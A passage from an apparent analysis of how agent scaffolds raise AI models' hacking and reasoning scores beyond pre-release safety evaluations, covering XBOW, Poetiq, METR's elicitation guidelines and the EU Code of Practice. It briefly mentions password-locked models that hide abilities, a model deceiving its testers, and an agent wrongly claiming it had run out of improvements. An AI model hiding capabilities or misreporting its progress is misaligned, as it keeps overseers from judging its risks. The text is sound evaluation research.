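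On identical tasks, that would be a scaffold–model interaction of at least 24 points, but it wouldn't show how large the overhang was. The platform might have added 24 points to GPT-5's score and nothing to o3's, or raised GPT-5's by 14 and lowered o3's by 10. A drop for o3 is plausible because de Moor and Ziegler found that early reasoning models did worse in their platform than models without reasoning. In one run, DeepSeek's R1 spent many minutes reasoning about a website before sending it any requests.

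OpenAI's scoring could have hidden an improvement too. Suppose an old model solves a challenge in 20% of attempts and a new one solves it in 40%. The chance of at least one success in 12 independent attempts is 93% for the old model and 99.8% for the new one, so doubling the success rate per attempt raises the pass@12 score by only about 7 points. XBOW reported that GPT-5 found vulnerabilities more consistently, which is the kind of improvement that pass@12 mostly conceals. Pass@12 may still be the better measure of danger, because an attacker can often try many times.

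Another reason for caution is that XBOW sells the platform it credits with the gain. In *GPT-5 is not a good web application tester in 2025*, strayvoltage (2025), a professional web application tester, suspected that companies like XBOW exaggerate what their agents do and play down the role of their human staff. The tester couldn't try XBOW's platform, so they ran GPT-5 in another security scaffold, Strix, on sites with obvious flaws. In two and a half days, GPT-5 found one vulnerability, and only after the tester had pointed it to the right place.

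This is weak evidence against XBOW, because the tester spent only $7.89, gave up on runs that seemed stuck, and admits that the test was unscientific and that they are biased against AI because it threatens their job. But it suggests that a GPT-5 customer with a different security scaffold might have seen nothing like XBOW's results.

### GPT-5 without a security scaffold

A year later, in *Baselines Before Architecture*, Dhakal, Neupane and Chaudhary (2026) provided a substitute for the missing comparison. They used XBOW's public benchmark of 104 web hacking tasks, which is separate from the company's internal tests. They ran GPT-5 through all the tasks twice in each of three general coding scaffolds (Codex, OpenCode and Pi), none of which has special features for security work. Every run had a newly generated flag, so memorised answers were useless. Spending was limited to $0.75 per task.

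| Scaffold | Solved, first pass | Solved, second pass | Solved in either | Solved in both |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Codex | 70 | 70 | 81 | 59 |
| OpenCode | 57 | 54 | 67 | 44 |
| Pi | 58 | 46 | 65 | 39 |

MAPTA, a security scaffold with separate roles for coordinating an attack and validating its result, had a reported score of 76.9% with GPT-5, or 80 tasks. That was about 10 points higher than GPT-5's score in Codex. Running Codex twice closed the gap, although MAPTA would presumably also gain from a second pass. Dhakal and colleagues also added security instructions to Codex's prompt, but the score didn't improve.

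The choice among the three coding scaffolds mattered more than the security features did. Codex solved 12 to 24 more tasks per pass than the other two. A tester who had picked Pi would have measured between 44% and 56%, which is 21 to 33 points below MAPTA. Part of Codex's lead may come from extra computation, since a pass cost about $28 in Codex and $12 in each of the others.

The best available estimate is that a security scaffold gave GPT-5 ten points more than a good plain scaffold did, but the overhang in August 2025 could have been larger. XBOW's platform may be better than MAPTA, and OpenAI's test scaffold was probably less capable than the 2026 version of Codex. But OpenAI's 12 attempts would have reduced the gap, as Codex's second pass did.

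Later models needed less help from scaffolding on these tasks. With GPT-5.2, Codex scored only about 5 points lower than PentestGPT V2, a more elaborate security scaffold. GPT-5.5 solved 96 of the 104 tasks in Codex, far more than GPT-5 had solved in MAPTA, so another scaffold could improve on that result by at most eight tasks.

### Gemini 3 in Poetiq's scaffold

Poetiq's results come from ARC-AGI-2, which preceded the puzzle games of ARC-AGI-3. Each task shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. It gets two attempts.

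Poetiq had adapted its scaffold to these puzzles before Gemini 3 existed. According to TechTalks' *Beyond raw intelligence*, the company integrated Gemini 3 and OpenAI's GPT-5.1 within hours of their release and announced its first results on November 20, 2025. The Decoder's *The ARC benchmark's fall marks another casualty of relentless AI optimization* (2025) reports that the model writes a program to solve each puzzle, and the scaffold runs it, checks the output and has the model fix any errors. The scaffold then combines several independent runs.

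The puzzles suit this method very well because they already include example pairs to test each program against. A program that fails any example is wrong, but it may pass them all and still implement the wrong rule.

ARC Prize (2025), the organisation behind the benchmark, verified the result on puzzles it doesn't publish. The table also includes Deep Think, a version of Gemini 3 that reasons for much longer. On one puzzle from the older ARC-AGI-1, Deep Think used 138,000 reasoning tokens, while Gemini 3 Pro used 96.

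| System | Score on ARC-AGI-2 | Cost per task |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 31% | $0.81 |
| Gemini 3 Deep Think | 45% | $77.16 |
| Gemini 3 Pro in Poetiq's scaffold | 54% | $30.57 |

Compared with Gemini 3 Pro alone, the scaffold added 23 points and multiplied the cost by 38. Some of this gain must come from the extra computation, but Poetiq's system evidently also used computation better than Deep Think, which cost two and a half times as much and scored lower.

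The overhang is 23 points if Google's testers used only Gemini 3 Pro, and 9 points if Deep Think counts as their best set-up for the same model. The hidden test set has 120 tasks (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026, *ARC Prize 2025*), so a 9-point difference is about 11 tasks and could be partly luck. Luck is a very unlikely explanation for a 23-point difference.

Poetiq also used the scaffold with Anthropic's Opus 4.5 and reported similar accuracy, at about $60 per task. Opus 4.5 scored 37.6% without the scaffold, so its gain would be roughly 16 points, somewhat less than Gemini's.

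### Hidden puzzles and later models

Poetiq first announced a score of over 60% on ARC-AGI-2's public puzzles, higher than its verified score on the hidden ones. The likely reason for the gap is contamination, meaning that public test questions end up in a model's training data. Poetiq had noted that many models do much worse on hidden tasks than on public ones, although it expected a smaller drop on ARC-AGI-2 than on ARC-AGI-1.

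ARC Prize found a sign of contamination when it verified Gemini 3. Deep Think's reasoning used ARC's number code for colours, although the prompt mentioned neither ARC nor colours. Poetiq said it had never trained its system on ARC-AGI-2 tasks, but the models inside that system could still be contaminated. The hidden puzzles in this test are only "semi-private" because testers have already sent them to commercial models. Chollet and colleagues keep another 120 tasks fully private for final competition scoring.

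Contamination raises the plain model's score too, so it doesn't necessarily exaggerate the gain from the scaffold. But it makes a comparison unreliable when one score comes from public tasks and the other from hidden ones, as in many announcements shortly after a release.

Within weeks, GPT-5.2 alone had almost caught up with Poetiq's system. The Decoder's *GPT-5.2 lands to top Google's Gemini 3 in the AI benchmark game* lists a verified score of 52.9% for the model, released in December 2025, and 17.6% for GPT-5.1. GPT-5.2 cost $1.90 per task, according to *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed (updated)*, about a sixteenth as much as Poetiq's system. Gemini Deep Think later reached 85%.

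By December 25, Poetiq had changed its prompt and code and reported 75% on the public puzzles with the new model, GPT-5.2, for less than $8 per task. GPT-5.2 scored 52.9% without the scaffold, but on hidden puzzles, so the 22-point difference doesn't measure the scaffold's contribution. Still, a better model doesn't make a scaffold obsolete if customers can use that model in it.

It is unclear how far the gain extends beyond ARC. When a critic objected that the solver might not transfer to practical work, Poetiq replied that the solver was specialised but the system that produced it was general. ARC Prize thought the scaffolds of this kind that it had seen were specific to one domain. It thought developers could build general ones for tasks where answers can be checked, and expected AI companies to eventually build such improvements into their own products.

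### The two cases and the four conditions

The cases provide evidence for different parts of the claim about release day.

| Condition | XBOW with GPT-5 | Poetiq with Gemini 3 Pro |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Scaffolds add capability | Not measured; about 10 points with MAPTA on other tasks | 23 points over the plain model, 9 over Deep Think |
| Existing scaffolds work on a new model at once | Results within eight days | Integrated within hours |
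| Testers lacked equally good scaffolds | Likely | Unknown for safety tests |
| The difference could change a safety decision | Unknown | Not for these puzzles |

Both cases are strong evidence that existing scaffolds work immediately with a new model. For its rerun on live websites, XBOW used the same agent and changed only the model. The cases are much weaker evidence about how well developers test their own models. OpenAI described a simple scaffold and acknowledged that a better one could raise its results, which makes an overhang likely for GPT-5. Google had no safety reason to maximise its score on coloured grids, so Poetiq's result is little evidence of how thoroughly Google tested for dangerous abilities.

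Neither case shows that the difference mattered for safety. OpenAI's threshold was for high cybersecurity risk, and a 79% pass rate on XBOW's benchmark doesn't show whether GPT-5 reached it. XBOW's platform had already scored 55% with models released before GPT-5. An attacker would also need a platform of similar quality, and XBOW's is a private product backed by human security experts. To settle the question, OpenAI would have had to run its own threshold tests in XBOW's platform.

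### Early access and poor fits in 2026

By the next spring, XBOW was getting models before their release. It had about two weeks of early access to GPT-5.5 before publishing results on April 23 (Ziegler, 2026, *GPT-5.5*). XBOW's benchmark consists of open-source applications frozen at versions with known vulnerabilities. GPT-5 missed 40% of the vulnerabilities, Anthropic's Opus 4.6 missed 18% and GPT-5.5 missed 10%. GPT-5.5 did better without an application's source code than GPT-5 did with it. GPT-5's 40% miss rate doesn't match its 79% pass rate from August, so XBOW had presumably changed the benchmark or the scoring in between.

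Results from XBOW's platform existed by launch day for GPT-5.5, whereas those for GPT-5 had appeared a week after launch. OpenAI could therefore in principle have considered the GPT-5.5 results before releasing the model. XBOW's customers had to wait longer to use it. *GPT-5.5 and XBOW* (Ford, 2026) announced the model's addition to the product on June 3, almost six weeks after the first results.

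Anthropic went further with Mythos Preview, a model it initially gave only to selected organisations. According to *Mythos for Offensive Security* (Ziegler, 2026), Anthropic invited XBOW around March to help assess the model's capability, and ten XBOW experts took part. In XBOW's platform, Mythos Preview missed 42% fewer vulnerabilities than Opus 4.6, and 55% fewer when both had the source code. Measuring the overhang requires something close to this, with a company that has a strong scaffold testing the model at the developer's request. At equal cost, though, Mythos Preview wasn't the best model on XBOW's benchmarks, so a customer with a fixed budget might have gained nothing by switching.

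Opus 4.7, released in 2026, fitted existing scaffolds less well. Anthropic warned users to re-tune their prompts and scaffolds because the model takes instructions literally. XBOW (2026) also found that it might need slightly different prompting, but called it extremely capable "if used well". It scored 98.5% on XBOW's test of reading screens. Opus 4.6 had been so weak at this that XBOW didn't use it to log in to websites. XBOW later left Opus 4.7 out of a chart of success by number of actions, because the model's unusual way of working with the platform made the measure less relevant.

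Mythos Preview did worse than older models at one task on XBOW's platform, judging whether a script is safe to run without affecting the customer's site. On difficult examples that XBOW's staff had labelled by hand, the small model Haiku 4.5 was right 90.1% of the time, Opus 4.6 81.2% and Mythos Preview 77.8%. XBOW had optimised the prompts for Haiku, so Ziegler considers Opus 4.6 the fairer comparison. Mythos Preview tended to apply the rules literally, while Opus 4.6 followed their intent, as the labels did.

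More precise rules might well remove this disadvantage. Until someone writes them, a firm that uses Mythos Preview in every part of its scaffold makes that part worse.

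## What evaluations before release elicit

The size of the scaffolding overhang depends on how testers choose their scaffolds, how many attempts and tokens they allow, and how long they keep working on a model that fails. These choices vary a lot, even among one developer's tests of the same model.

### METR's guidelines

METR (2024) published guidelines for estimating what a model could do with moderate further elicitation, without doing all of it. The tester starts with the best available scaffold, which must at least let the model reason in steps, use a command line and handle tasks too long for its context window. A tester with several scaffolds should run them all and keep the highest score, or justify running only some.

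The tester then runs the model on practice tasks, kept separate from the test tasks, and sorts its failures into three kinds.

| Kind of failure | Example | Treatment in the final test |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Spurious | The scaffold cuts off part of the instructions, or the model refuses on ethical grounds | Fix it and rerun the task, or count the run as a success |
| Tradeoff | The model checks each step so carefully that it runs out of tokens | Treat it as spurious, or accept it after trying to fix it on the practice tasks |
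| Real | The model reasons wrongly about a difficult technical concept | Accept it after trying to fix it on the practice tasks |

A failure is spurious if a small fix would remove it on almost any kind of task. Counting runs that fail this way as successes prevents a trivial fault from hiding a dangerous ability.

The "real" category also includes failures caused by a basic scaffold, if a better one would take a lot of work to design. That makes sense for a tester who would have to do the work, but some customers have already done it by release day. XBOW, for example, had built its specialised hacking agents and validators before GPT-5 came out. A tester without access to such a platform could follow the guidelines correctly and still miss the capability it adds.

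At the end, the tester declares that they know of no easy way to improve the score dramatically. METR recommends checking this later by having another team try. It also suggests trying the procedure on a "password-locked" model, which developers have trained to hide an ability unless the prompt contains a password. Because the developers know what the model can do, they can measure how much of the ability the tester recovers without the password. *The Elicitation Game* (2025) used such models to compare elicitation techniques. It notes that people have sometimes drawn out hidden abilities from models long after release.

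In its *autonomy evals guide*, METR hopes that a small, experienced team could do all this within a month. METR had not yet run a full evaluation this way when it published the guidelines, and it called them informed guesses. According to Starace, METR later spent two to three engineer-weeks tuning scaffolds for two models in its main time-horizon study, and less on the others. An outside evaluator with two weeks of early access, about what XBOW had with GPT-5.5, would have to do most of this work in advance on an older model.

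### OpenAI's tests of GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI put a lot of effort into eliciting GPT-6 Astra's hacking ability. Its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes attacks on a widely used browser and on a kernel, the core of an operating system. The model worked in the standard Codex scaffold with web access and up to 64 subagents. Experts supervised the runs but weren't allowed to contribute ideas.

The model needed 29 hours for its first successful attack on the browser, so a tester with a one-day limit would have recorded a failure. The experts then found that the browser version it had attacked lacked some of the usual protections, and the model took another 12 hours to adapt the attack to the official release.

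OpenAI's automated tests of the same model used various limits.

| Test | Task | Attempts and limits |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ExploitBench | Turn known flaws in a browser's JavaScript engine into attacks | Five attempts per flaw, with progress pooled |
| ExploitGym | Turn known software flaws into working attacks | A token limit but no time limit |
| SRE-Bench | Work out how programs function without their source code | Scores for one attempt and for the best of four |
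| PostTrainBench Lite | Improve a small open model by training it further | Five hours on one graphics processor |
| MLE-Bench Revised | Solve data-science competition problems | Up to three submissions that return a score |

OpenAI concluded that the model had reached its Critical threshold for cybersecurity, so a better scaffold couldn't have changed that conclusion. Under-elicitation matters more for AI self-improvement, where OpenAI judged the model below the High threshold. PostTrainBench Lite allows half as much time as the full version. For MLE-Bench Revised, OpenAI uses a scaffold with extra computation to generate a reference set of good solutions, then ranks solutions produced without that scaffold against the reference set. This is a sensible way to compare models, but the scores probably understate the best result OpenAI could get.

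On another self-improvement test, the model scored 78% on 41 real bugs from OpenAI's research, which was also below the threshold. A 10-point gain from a better scaffold would mean solving about four more bugs. OpenAI says it tried a variety of scaffolds and prompts where relevant, but it calls its results a lower bound because other scaffolds, longer runs or further fine-tuning could reveal more capability.

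Refusals can hide more ability than a weak scaffold does. On 60 questions about practical problems in making biological weapons, GPT-6 Astra scored 63%. Counting every refusal as a correct answer raised the score to 90%, past the 80% that OpenAI uses as an indicator of High capability. The 90% is an upper bound, since the model would presumably have got some of the questions it refused wrong. For its tests of more advanced biology, OpenAI also used a "helpful-only" version of the model, which doesn't refuse.

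Testers may not get a model's best score at its maximum reasoning effort. A correction to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 states that the model did best on Vending-Bench, a simulated business, at high effort rather than the maximum.

Developers also don't always test the strongest set-up they sell. In 2025, OpenAI offered a "pro" setting of GPT-5 that used extra computation in parallel, but it didn't rerun its safety evaluations in that setting because it considered the ordinary model's results strong proxies. An earlier model's pro version had no safety report, and a critic objected that such reports are supposed to cover the whole system. The objection is strongest for tasks whose answers can be checked reliably, because extra attempts help most there.

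### Outside evaluators

Irregular, a security company that also tested GPT-6 Astra, got a less alarming result on hardened targets than OpenAI did. The model solved 86 of 226 challenges in Irregular's main test, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* concludes that the model could pose a meaningful risk to real systems, but that the abilities Irregular observed "did not extend to successful attacks against fully hardened targets".

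OpenAI's own attacks on a hardened browser and kernel had succeeded. Attacks on hardened systems are central to OpenAI's definition of the Critical level, so the two sets of tests conflicted on the most important question. The difference in results doesn't measure the scaffold's effect, because the targets also differed and Irregular's sandbox had no public internet access. But if OpenAI had relied only on Irregular's tests, it could easily have underrated the model.

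For biology, OpenAI gave the nonprofit SecureBio pre-release versions of the model, including a helpful-only version, and switched off the software that blocks dangerous answers. On SecureBio's virology questions, OpenAI measured a score of 55.8%, or 63.1% with refusals counted as correct. SecureBio excluded refused questions and got 57.8%. All three scores are far above OpenAI's threshold of 31%, so the scoring method didn't affect the conclusion.

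In September 2026, Anthropic reported that METR's external tests of Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 were consistent with one of its own risk assessments.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) builds simulated networks for models to attack. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports results for the hardest of these, which has no planted way in. With their cyber safeguards off, both models compromised the network in every completed run without human help, while GPT-5.6 Sol never did. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports 12 runs for GPT-6.2 Astra.

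If the runs were independent, 12 successes out of 12 imply a success rate of at least 78% with 95% confidence. A better scaffold could make the attack cheaper or faster, but it could hardly change the conclusion that the model can carry it out. Sol's result is less conclusive, because a model that always fails in one scaffold may sometimes succeed in another. AISI published these results almost three months after OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra.

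### How much METR gained from better scaffolds

In 2024, METR compared the gains from a developer's training with those from an evaluator's scaffold, using models that are now obsolete. It gave agents 195 fairly easy tasks, including programming, server repair and general questions, with 500,000 tokens for each. Raw GPT-4 solved 5% of the tasks in a simple scaffold. After OpenAI's post-training, which teaches a raw model to follow instructions and use tools, GPT-4 solved 30% in the same scaffold.

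METR then added tools to the scaffold for browsing, editing files and structured reasoning, and had the model propose eight actions at each step so that a separately trained rater could choose one. These changes raised the score to 38%, but the gain was not statistically significant. Each score had a margin of error of about 6 points, so the true gain could plausibly have been between zero and about 16 points.

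Two open-source scaffolds of the time, AutoGPT and a version of ReAct, did noticeably worse with GPT-4 than METR's simple scaffold did. A customer who used one of them would have got less out of the model than METR did.

METR tentatively concluded that it isn't easy to add a lot of capability once a developer has trained a model well for agent work. It cautioned that its results might not apply to dangerous tasks, because OpenAI had probably trained the model less for those, which may leave more room for improvement. METR also had only limited access for fine-tuning and left out many known techniques. On the other hand, it selected some tasks because a similar agent could do them, which may have exaggerated the gains.

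METR's February 2026 comparison with commercial scaffolds is more relevant to what matters on release day. METR repeatedly redrew the results at random and recalculated both scaffolds' time horizons each time. Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of these resamples with Opus 4.5, and Codex beat Triframe in 14.5% with GPT-5. A share near 50% means that neither scaffold had a detectable advantage.

METR checked whether its token budgets for the commercial scaffolds, 8 million per task for Opus 4.5 and 16 million for GPT-5, were too small. It plotted performance against token use, counting any run still unfinished at a given point as a failure. With Claude Code, performance hadn't clearly levelled off at 8 million tokens, so METR repeated the measurement with 32 million. The preliminary time horizon barely changed. METR didn't repeat the measurement with a larger budget for GPT-5 in Codex.

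Earlier tests with Sonnet 3.7, Opus 4 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max hadn't found major gains from the commercial scaffolds either. METR also appears to have used the better of its two scaffolds for each model, since ReAct did better with Opus 4.5 and Triframe did better with GPT-5 in preliminary results. Its guidelines recommend choosing scaffolds this way, and here that was enough to match products that had taken much more engineering.

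The limits described earlier still apply, including that the two products were roughly adapted and had no human user. METR adds that prompts discouraging agents from giving up early might have helped the products moderately.

The resampling figures show which scaffold was ahead, but not how large a difference the test could have missed. If the ratio between two time horizons had a standard error of 25% (an assumed figure), the Opus result would be compatible with a true advantage of about 50% for Claude Code. METR's test is still the strongest evidence against a large overhang in autonomous software work, because it compares public scaffolds with evaluators' scaffolds on the same tasks. It is weaker evidence about hacking, where platforms like XBOW's are far more specialised than Codex or Claude Code.

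### Evidence of under-elicitation

A 2026 experiment on optimization tasks found much larger gains. An agent running Opus 4.6 had to write a prompt that would make a smaller model produce poems that a hidden judge scored highly. The agent wasn't given the judge's preferences, but it could use a limited number of the judge's scores to work them out.

The researchers gave some agents general advice and a scaffold with "handoffs". Whenever an agent submitted its answer, the scaffold started a new agent and gave it the previous agent's summary, saved prompt and results. Together, the advice and handoffs roughly doubled the final score at every budget.

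One sentence telling GPT-5.5 that the task was learnable and that near-perfect scores were possible raised its score from 0.133 to 0.412. Repeatedly telling Opus to work harder was less useful. In 13 of 15 runs, it eventually claimed to have run out of improvements, although on average more than half the budget was left.

METR's guidelines class it as a spurious failure when an agent gives up with plenty of budget left, so a tester who followed them should have tried to fix this. Running the agent once in a standard loop would have measured about half of what it could do.

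Some of the gain probably came from extra computation. At one budget, the agents with the best context handling used about 2.4 times as many tokens as those with the advice alone. The sentence about near-perfect scores also gave the agent true information about the task. Someone attacking a real network wouldn't know whether the attack could succeed, though they could tell the model that it would. Since every task involved poems and one of five judges, the doubling may not carry over to hacking or research.

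Large gaps have also appeared on programming tasks. Starace cites a forecasting paper by Pimpale and colleagues (2025) that reports two scores for Claude 3.5 Sonnet on SWE-bench Verified, 33% with low elicitation and 62.2% with high. The best and worst of nine scaffolds for this model on the public leaderboard differ by almost the same amount. The gap would count as an overhang at release only if the developer had tested with low elicitation when the better scaffold already existed. For the much later Opus 4.5, scores on this benchmark with a minimal scaffold and a rich one differed by less than a point, so the older result is a poor guide to how current models perform on the same tasks.

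### The 2025 dispute about safety policies

In 2025, people interested in AI safety argued online about whether safety policies ignore a large overhang. The critic who started the dispute counted both the overhang at release and abilities that people would discover only with future techniques. When OpenAI released GPT-3, nobody knew most of what it could do. The critic argued that companies now move on to the next model before they understand the current one, so undiscovered abilities accumulate. A policy based on measured ability could then trigger too late, when the model's real ability is already well past the threshold.

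One reply was that training now does most of this elicitation. The participant argued that reinforcement learning should bring out most of the easily reached ability on tasks like those in training, at a similar computation budget, and that the gap had shrunk or stayed the same since GPT-4. Another participant noted that Claude Opus 4 scored 67% on SWE-bench with just a command-line tool and 74% in a fuller set-up. METR's 2024 experiment also found that OpenAI's training raised performance far more than METR's scaffold did.

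The person who made the argument about training accepted that models' abilities may remain under-elicited on messy real-world tasks, where success is hard to check. As a rough upper limit, they proposed assuming that a model with better elicitation could do as well on messy tasks as on the kinds of task it trained on. A safety tester could then use a model's programming performance as a cautious estimate of its ability in other autonomous work. However, it is hard to define equal performance on two very different kinds of task.

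Participants disagreed about whether agents' mistakes in simulated shops and web browsing reflected under-elicitation. One thought they did, because the models made far fewer such errors in Claude Code, where they had a better scaffold and more relevant training. Another replied that models may simply be worse at using a browser than at programming.

A sceptic asked for an example of a task that current models failed but could do with better elicitation. The critic named techniques, such as prompting and fine-tuning, but no task, and argued that the lack of an example proved little because people would know much more about using these models in three years. Another participant suggested testing whether the best model from 6, 12 or 18 months earlier could match current models if people elicited it as well as possible.

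Later evidence mostly supports the reply about training, including its exception for messy tasks. METR found no clear gain from commercial scaffolds on software tasks, but the optimization agents improved a lot. The large gap on ARC-AGI-3 is a partial counterexample because success in those games is easy to check. However, OpenAI already used the better context handling in its own products, so its testers had access to it.

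The critic also thought evaluators faced a dilemma. If they elicit a model's capabilities poorly, their results give false reassurance, but if they do it well in public, they show companies how to make models more capable. Evaluators could publish scores and keep their best scaffolds private, but then outsiders couldn't check how good those scaffolds were.

### How to measure the overhang

METR's 2026 comparison came after the models' release and didn't test dangerous abilities. XBOW tested hacking but never ran GPT-5 in OpenAI's scaffold on the same tasks. An evaluator with early access could fill these gaps with a four-step test:

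1. Before release, choose tasks near a capability threshold that have reliable automatic checks and that no one has used to tune a scaffold. Fix the token budgets, number of attempts and method of analysis in advance.
2. Run the old and new models in the evaluator's scaffold and in several public scaffolds, with the same tasks and budgets and with safeguards off.
3. On release day, save the current versions of the public scaffolds and run the new model in them.
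4. Three months later, run the new model again in the evaluator's scaffold, the saved public scaffolds and the best scaffolds then available.

Running both the old and new models shows how well the scaffold's effect on the old model predicts its effect on the new one. Pre-release results can still affect the developer's decision, and the release-day run catches scaffolds that companies tuned during early access. The last run separates the overhang at release from gains due to scaffolds invented later. If the score also changes in the evaluator's unchanged scaffold, the developer may have modified the model after the first test.

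Picking the highest-scoring public scaffold would exaggerate the overhang, because some of its lead would be due to luck. The evaluator can avoid this by choosing the scaffold on half the tasks and measuring its advantage on the other half.

The evaluator also needs to try several budgets, to see whether the gap closes when the plainer scaffold gets more tokens. METR could estimate results for smaller budgets from its 2024 runs by ignoring anything the agents did after a certain point, because the agents didn't know their budgets. In 2026 it told agents how many tokens they had left. An agent might work differently if it knows it has fewer tokens, so an evaluator who gives agents this information should run each budget separately.

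The number of scaffolds an evaluation needs depends on the claim it is meant to support. One public scaffold is enough to show that some customers can get better performance from a model than the evaluator did. Hardy and colleagues found that benchmarks rank particular pairings of a model and a scaffold very reliably, with coefficients from 0.94 to 0.99, but a claim about public scaffolds in general requires testing several of them, and adding more tasks is no substitute.

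Zhang, Xu and colleagues argue that people shouldn't compare agents' scores on long tasks unless the testers disclose their scaffolds, including how they build the context, handle tool calls and check results. They accept comparisons that use one specified scaffold for every model or that deliberately vary both scaffolds and models. Only varying both can reveal an overhang. Disclosure also lets another team rerun the evaluator's part of the test after release. If a scaffold is strong at hacking, the evaluator could share its code only with trusted testers and publish the budgets and number of attempts.

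The number of tasks needed depends on how small an overhang the evaluator wants to detect. Suppose success rates are near 50% and all runs are independent. To have an 80% chance of detecting a 10-point overhang at the usual 5% significance level, the evaluator needs about 390 tasks with each of the two scaffolds. Detecting a 10-point interaction between scaffold and model takes about 780 tasks for each of the four pairings, or just over 3,100 runs. Using the same tasks throughout should reduce these numbers, because differences in task difficulty partly cancel out.

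An evaluator may be able to do that many runs for short tasks, but not for attacks that take a day or more, such as OpenAI's attack on the browser. With 40 tasks and one attempt at each, the margin of error on the overhang would be about 22 points either way. The evaluator would then miss most overhangs of the size that METR or Dhakal and colleagues could have found, even if they were large enough to carry a model over a threshold.

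## How capability thresholds can allow for scaffolds

An evaluator with 40 tasks could easily miss an overhang of ten points, so a developer may have to decide whether to release a model based on a score that is too low. The developer can allow for this with a safety margin, by treating the model as if it had reached the threshold while its score is still some distance below. The EU's code of practice and the companies' own frameworks differ in what they require, but they mostly leave the size of the margin to the developer.

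### A score below the threshold

Suppose a developer sets its threshold for hacking ability at a score of 60, and its new model scores 48 in pre-release tests. After each of its four previous launches, the developer measured how much higher the model scored in the best public scaffold than in the developer's own. The overhangs were 3, 5, 8 and 15 points.

| Margin | Adjusted score | Decision |
| --- | --- | --- |
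| None | 48 | Below the threshold |
| Average overhang (7.75 points) | 55.75 | Below the threshold |
| Largest overhang (15 points) | 63 | Above the threshold |

The new model is really above the threshold if its overhang is 12 points or more. One of the four earlier models had an overhang that large, so a developer that uses the average is taking a considerable risk.

Even the largest past overhang, 15 points, isn't a safe upper limit for the new model. If the new model and the four earlier ones are all equally likely to have the largest overhang, there is a one-in-five chance that the new model's exceeds 15 points. To reduce that chance to one in twenty, the developer would need records for 19 earlier models, and the oldest of those would be poor evidence about current ones.

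The risk is higher if overhangs are growing. If the four figures are in order of release, a straight line through them predicts an overhang of 17.5 points for the next model, and steady percentage growth predicts about 24. With either overhang, the new model would be well above the threshold.

Past overhangs can also be smaller than a new model's because the earlier models were weaker. A scaffold that raises a weak model from 5% to 8% adds only three points. The same improvement in log-odds would raise a model from 48% to 60%, the threshold here.

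The score of 48 is also uncertain. If it comes from 100 independent tasks, its standard error is 5 points. Even if the developer knew that the overhang was exactly 7.75 points, there would be roughly a 20% chance that the model's true score in the public scaffold was 60 or more.

### The cost of each error

If the margin is too small, the developer releases a dangerous model with ordinary protections. If it is too large, the developer adds safeguards it doesn't need, which use computation and may delay the launch or block legitimate security researchers. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, puts the computing overhead of OpenAI's new monitoring at about 20%.

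Let q be the probability that the model is really above the threshold, M the expected cost of missing this, and F the cost of a false alarm. Stronger safeguards are worthwhile if

q × M > (1 − q) × F

If q is one in four, safeguards are worthwhile when M is more than three times F. Suppose releasing a model above the threshold without safeguards has a 1% chance of causing $200 billion of damage, so M is $2 billion. The developer should then accept the risk of a false alarm if the unnecessary safeguards would cost less than about $670 million.

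False alarms do more harm at some thresholds than at others. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) requires strong safeguards before the release of a model at the "High" level, but at the "Critical" level it requires OpenAI to halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards. A generous margin at that level could therefore halt development by mistake. And if margins are so large that every new model counts as dangerous, the threshold no longer helps identify which models need more protection.

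The errors also differ in how easily the developer can correct them. The developer can remove unnecessary safeguards a few weeks after launch, once it has run the model in public scaffolds, but it can't undo an attack. For a model that scores 48, it therefore makes sense to start with the larger margin and reduce it as results come in.

### The EU Code of Practice

The EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues) is a voluntary guide that developers can follow to show they comply with the AI Act. Its safety chapter applies to models that pose "systemic" risks, such as helping with biological weapons or large cyberattacks.

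Appendix 3.2 contains the duties on elicitation. Developers must use "at least state-of-the-art" techniques to minimise two risks: that tests under-elicit the model, and that the model deceives its testers. The appendix gives examples of what they can adapt, including scaffolding, tools, prompts, fine-tuning and the computation available during the test. At a minimum, developers must do two things:

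1. Match the elicitation abilities of the misuse actors in the relevant risk scenario.
2. Match the context in which people will use the model, for example with equivalent scaffolding or tool access. This covers products planned or considered for the model. It also covers products that currently use similar models, if the developer knows of them and can't rule out a similar use of its own model.

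The second duty addresses the overhang at release almost directly. A company testing a new coding model knows that customers will run it in Cursor and Devin, so it has to test with something equivalent. Likewise, a company testing hacking ability almost certainly knows about XBOW.

Some scaffolds still fall outside these duties. A criminal group won't announce the scaffold it has built, so the developer can't match it under the second duty. The first duty may cover it, but the developer writes the risk scenario and has to guess how skilled the group is. In its rules on protecting models from theft, the Code describes non-state attackers as comparable to ten experienced professionals with several months and up to €1 million. The Code doesn't require developers to use this description for elicitation, but a developer that did would have to match a serious scaffold-building effort.

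The meaning of "equivalent" is also open to dispute. METR's results suggest that a simple loop can perform as well as a commercial scaffold for some models. But GPT-5.4's scores on CORE-Bench differed by 44 points between two scaffolds, so a developer would have to show equivalence for each new model.

A developer also cannot match a scaffold that someone writes after the tests. Samwald and colleagues rely on the safety margin to cover this, since it must allow for under-elicitation and for improvements in capability after the assessment. The margin has to be "appropriate", but no figure is given, so the developer in the example could try to defend either 7.75 or 15 points. It would have to explain its choice in a report to the EU's AI Office and list the foreseeable conditions under which its reasoning would no longer hold. If it chose 7.75 points, the AI Office could ask why it had ignored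 the 15-point case.

### The exemption for similarly safe models

Developers normally have to use independent outside evaluators in addition to their own tests. They can skip the outside evaluation if the model is "similarly safe or safer" compared with a reference model. The reference can be a model that has passed a full assessment, or one that was on the market before the Code was published.

To qualify, a model must score no higher than the reference on relevant lightweight benchmarks, apart from negligible error and minor gains that don't materially increase the risk. It must also have no foreseeable new risk scenario and no known difference from the reference that would materially raise the risk.

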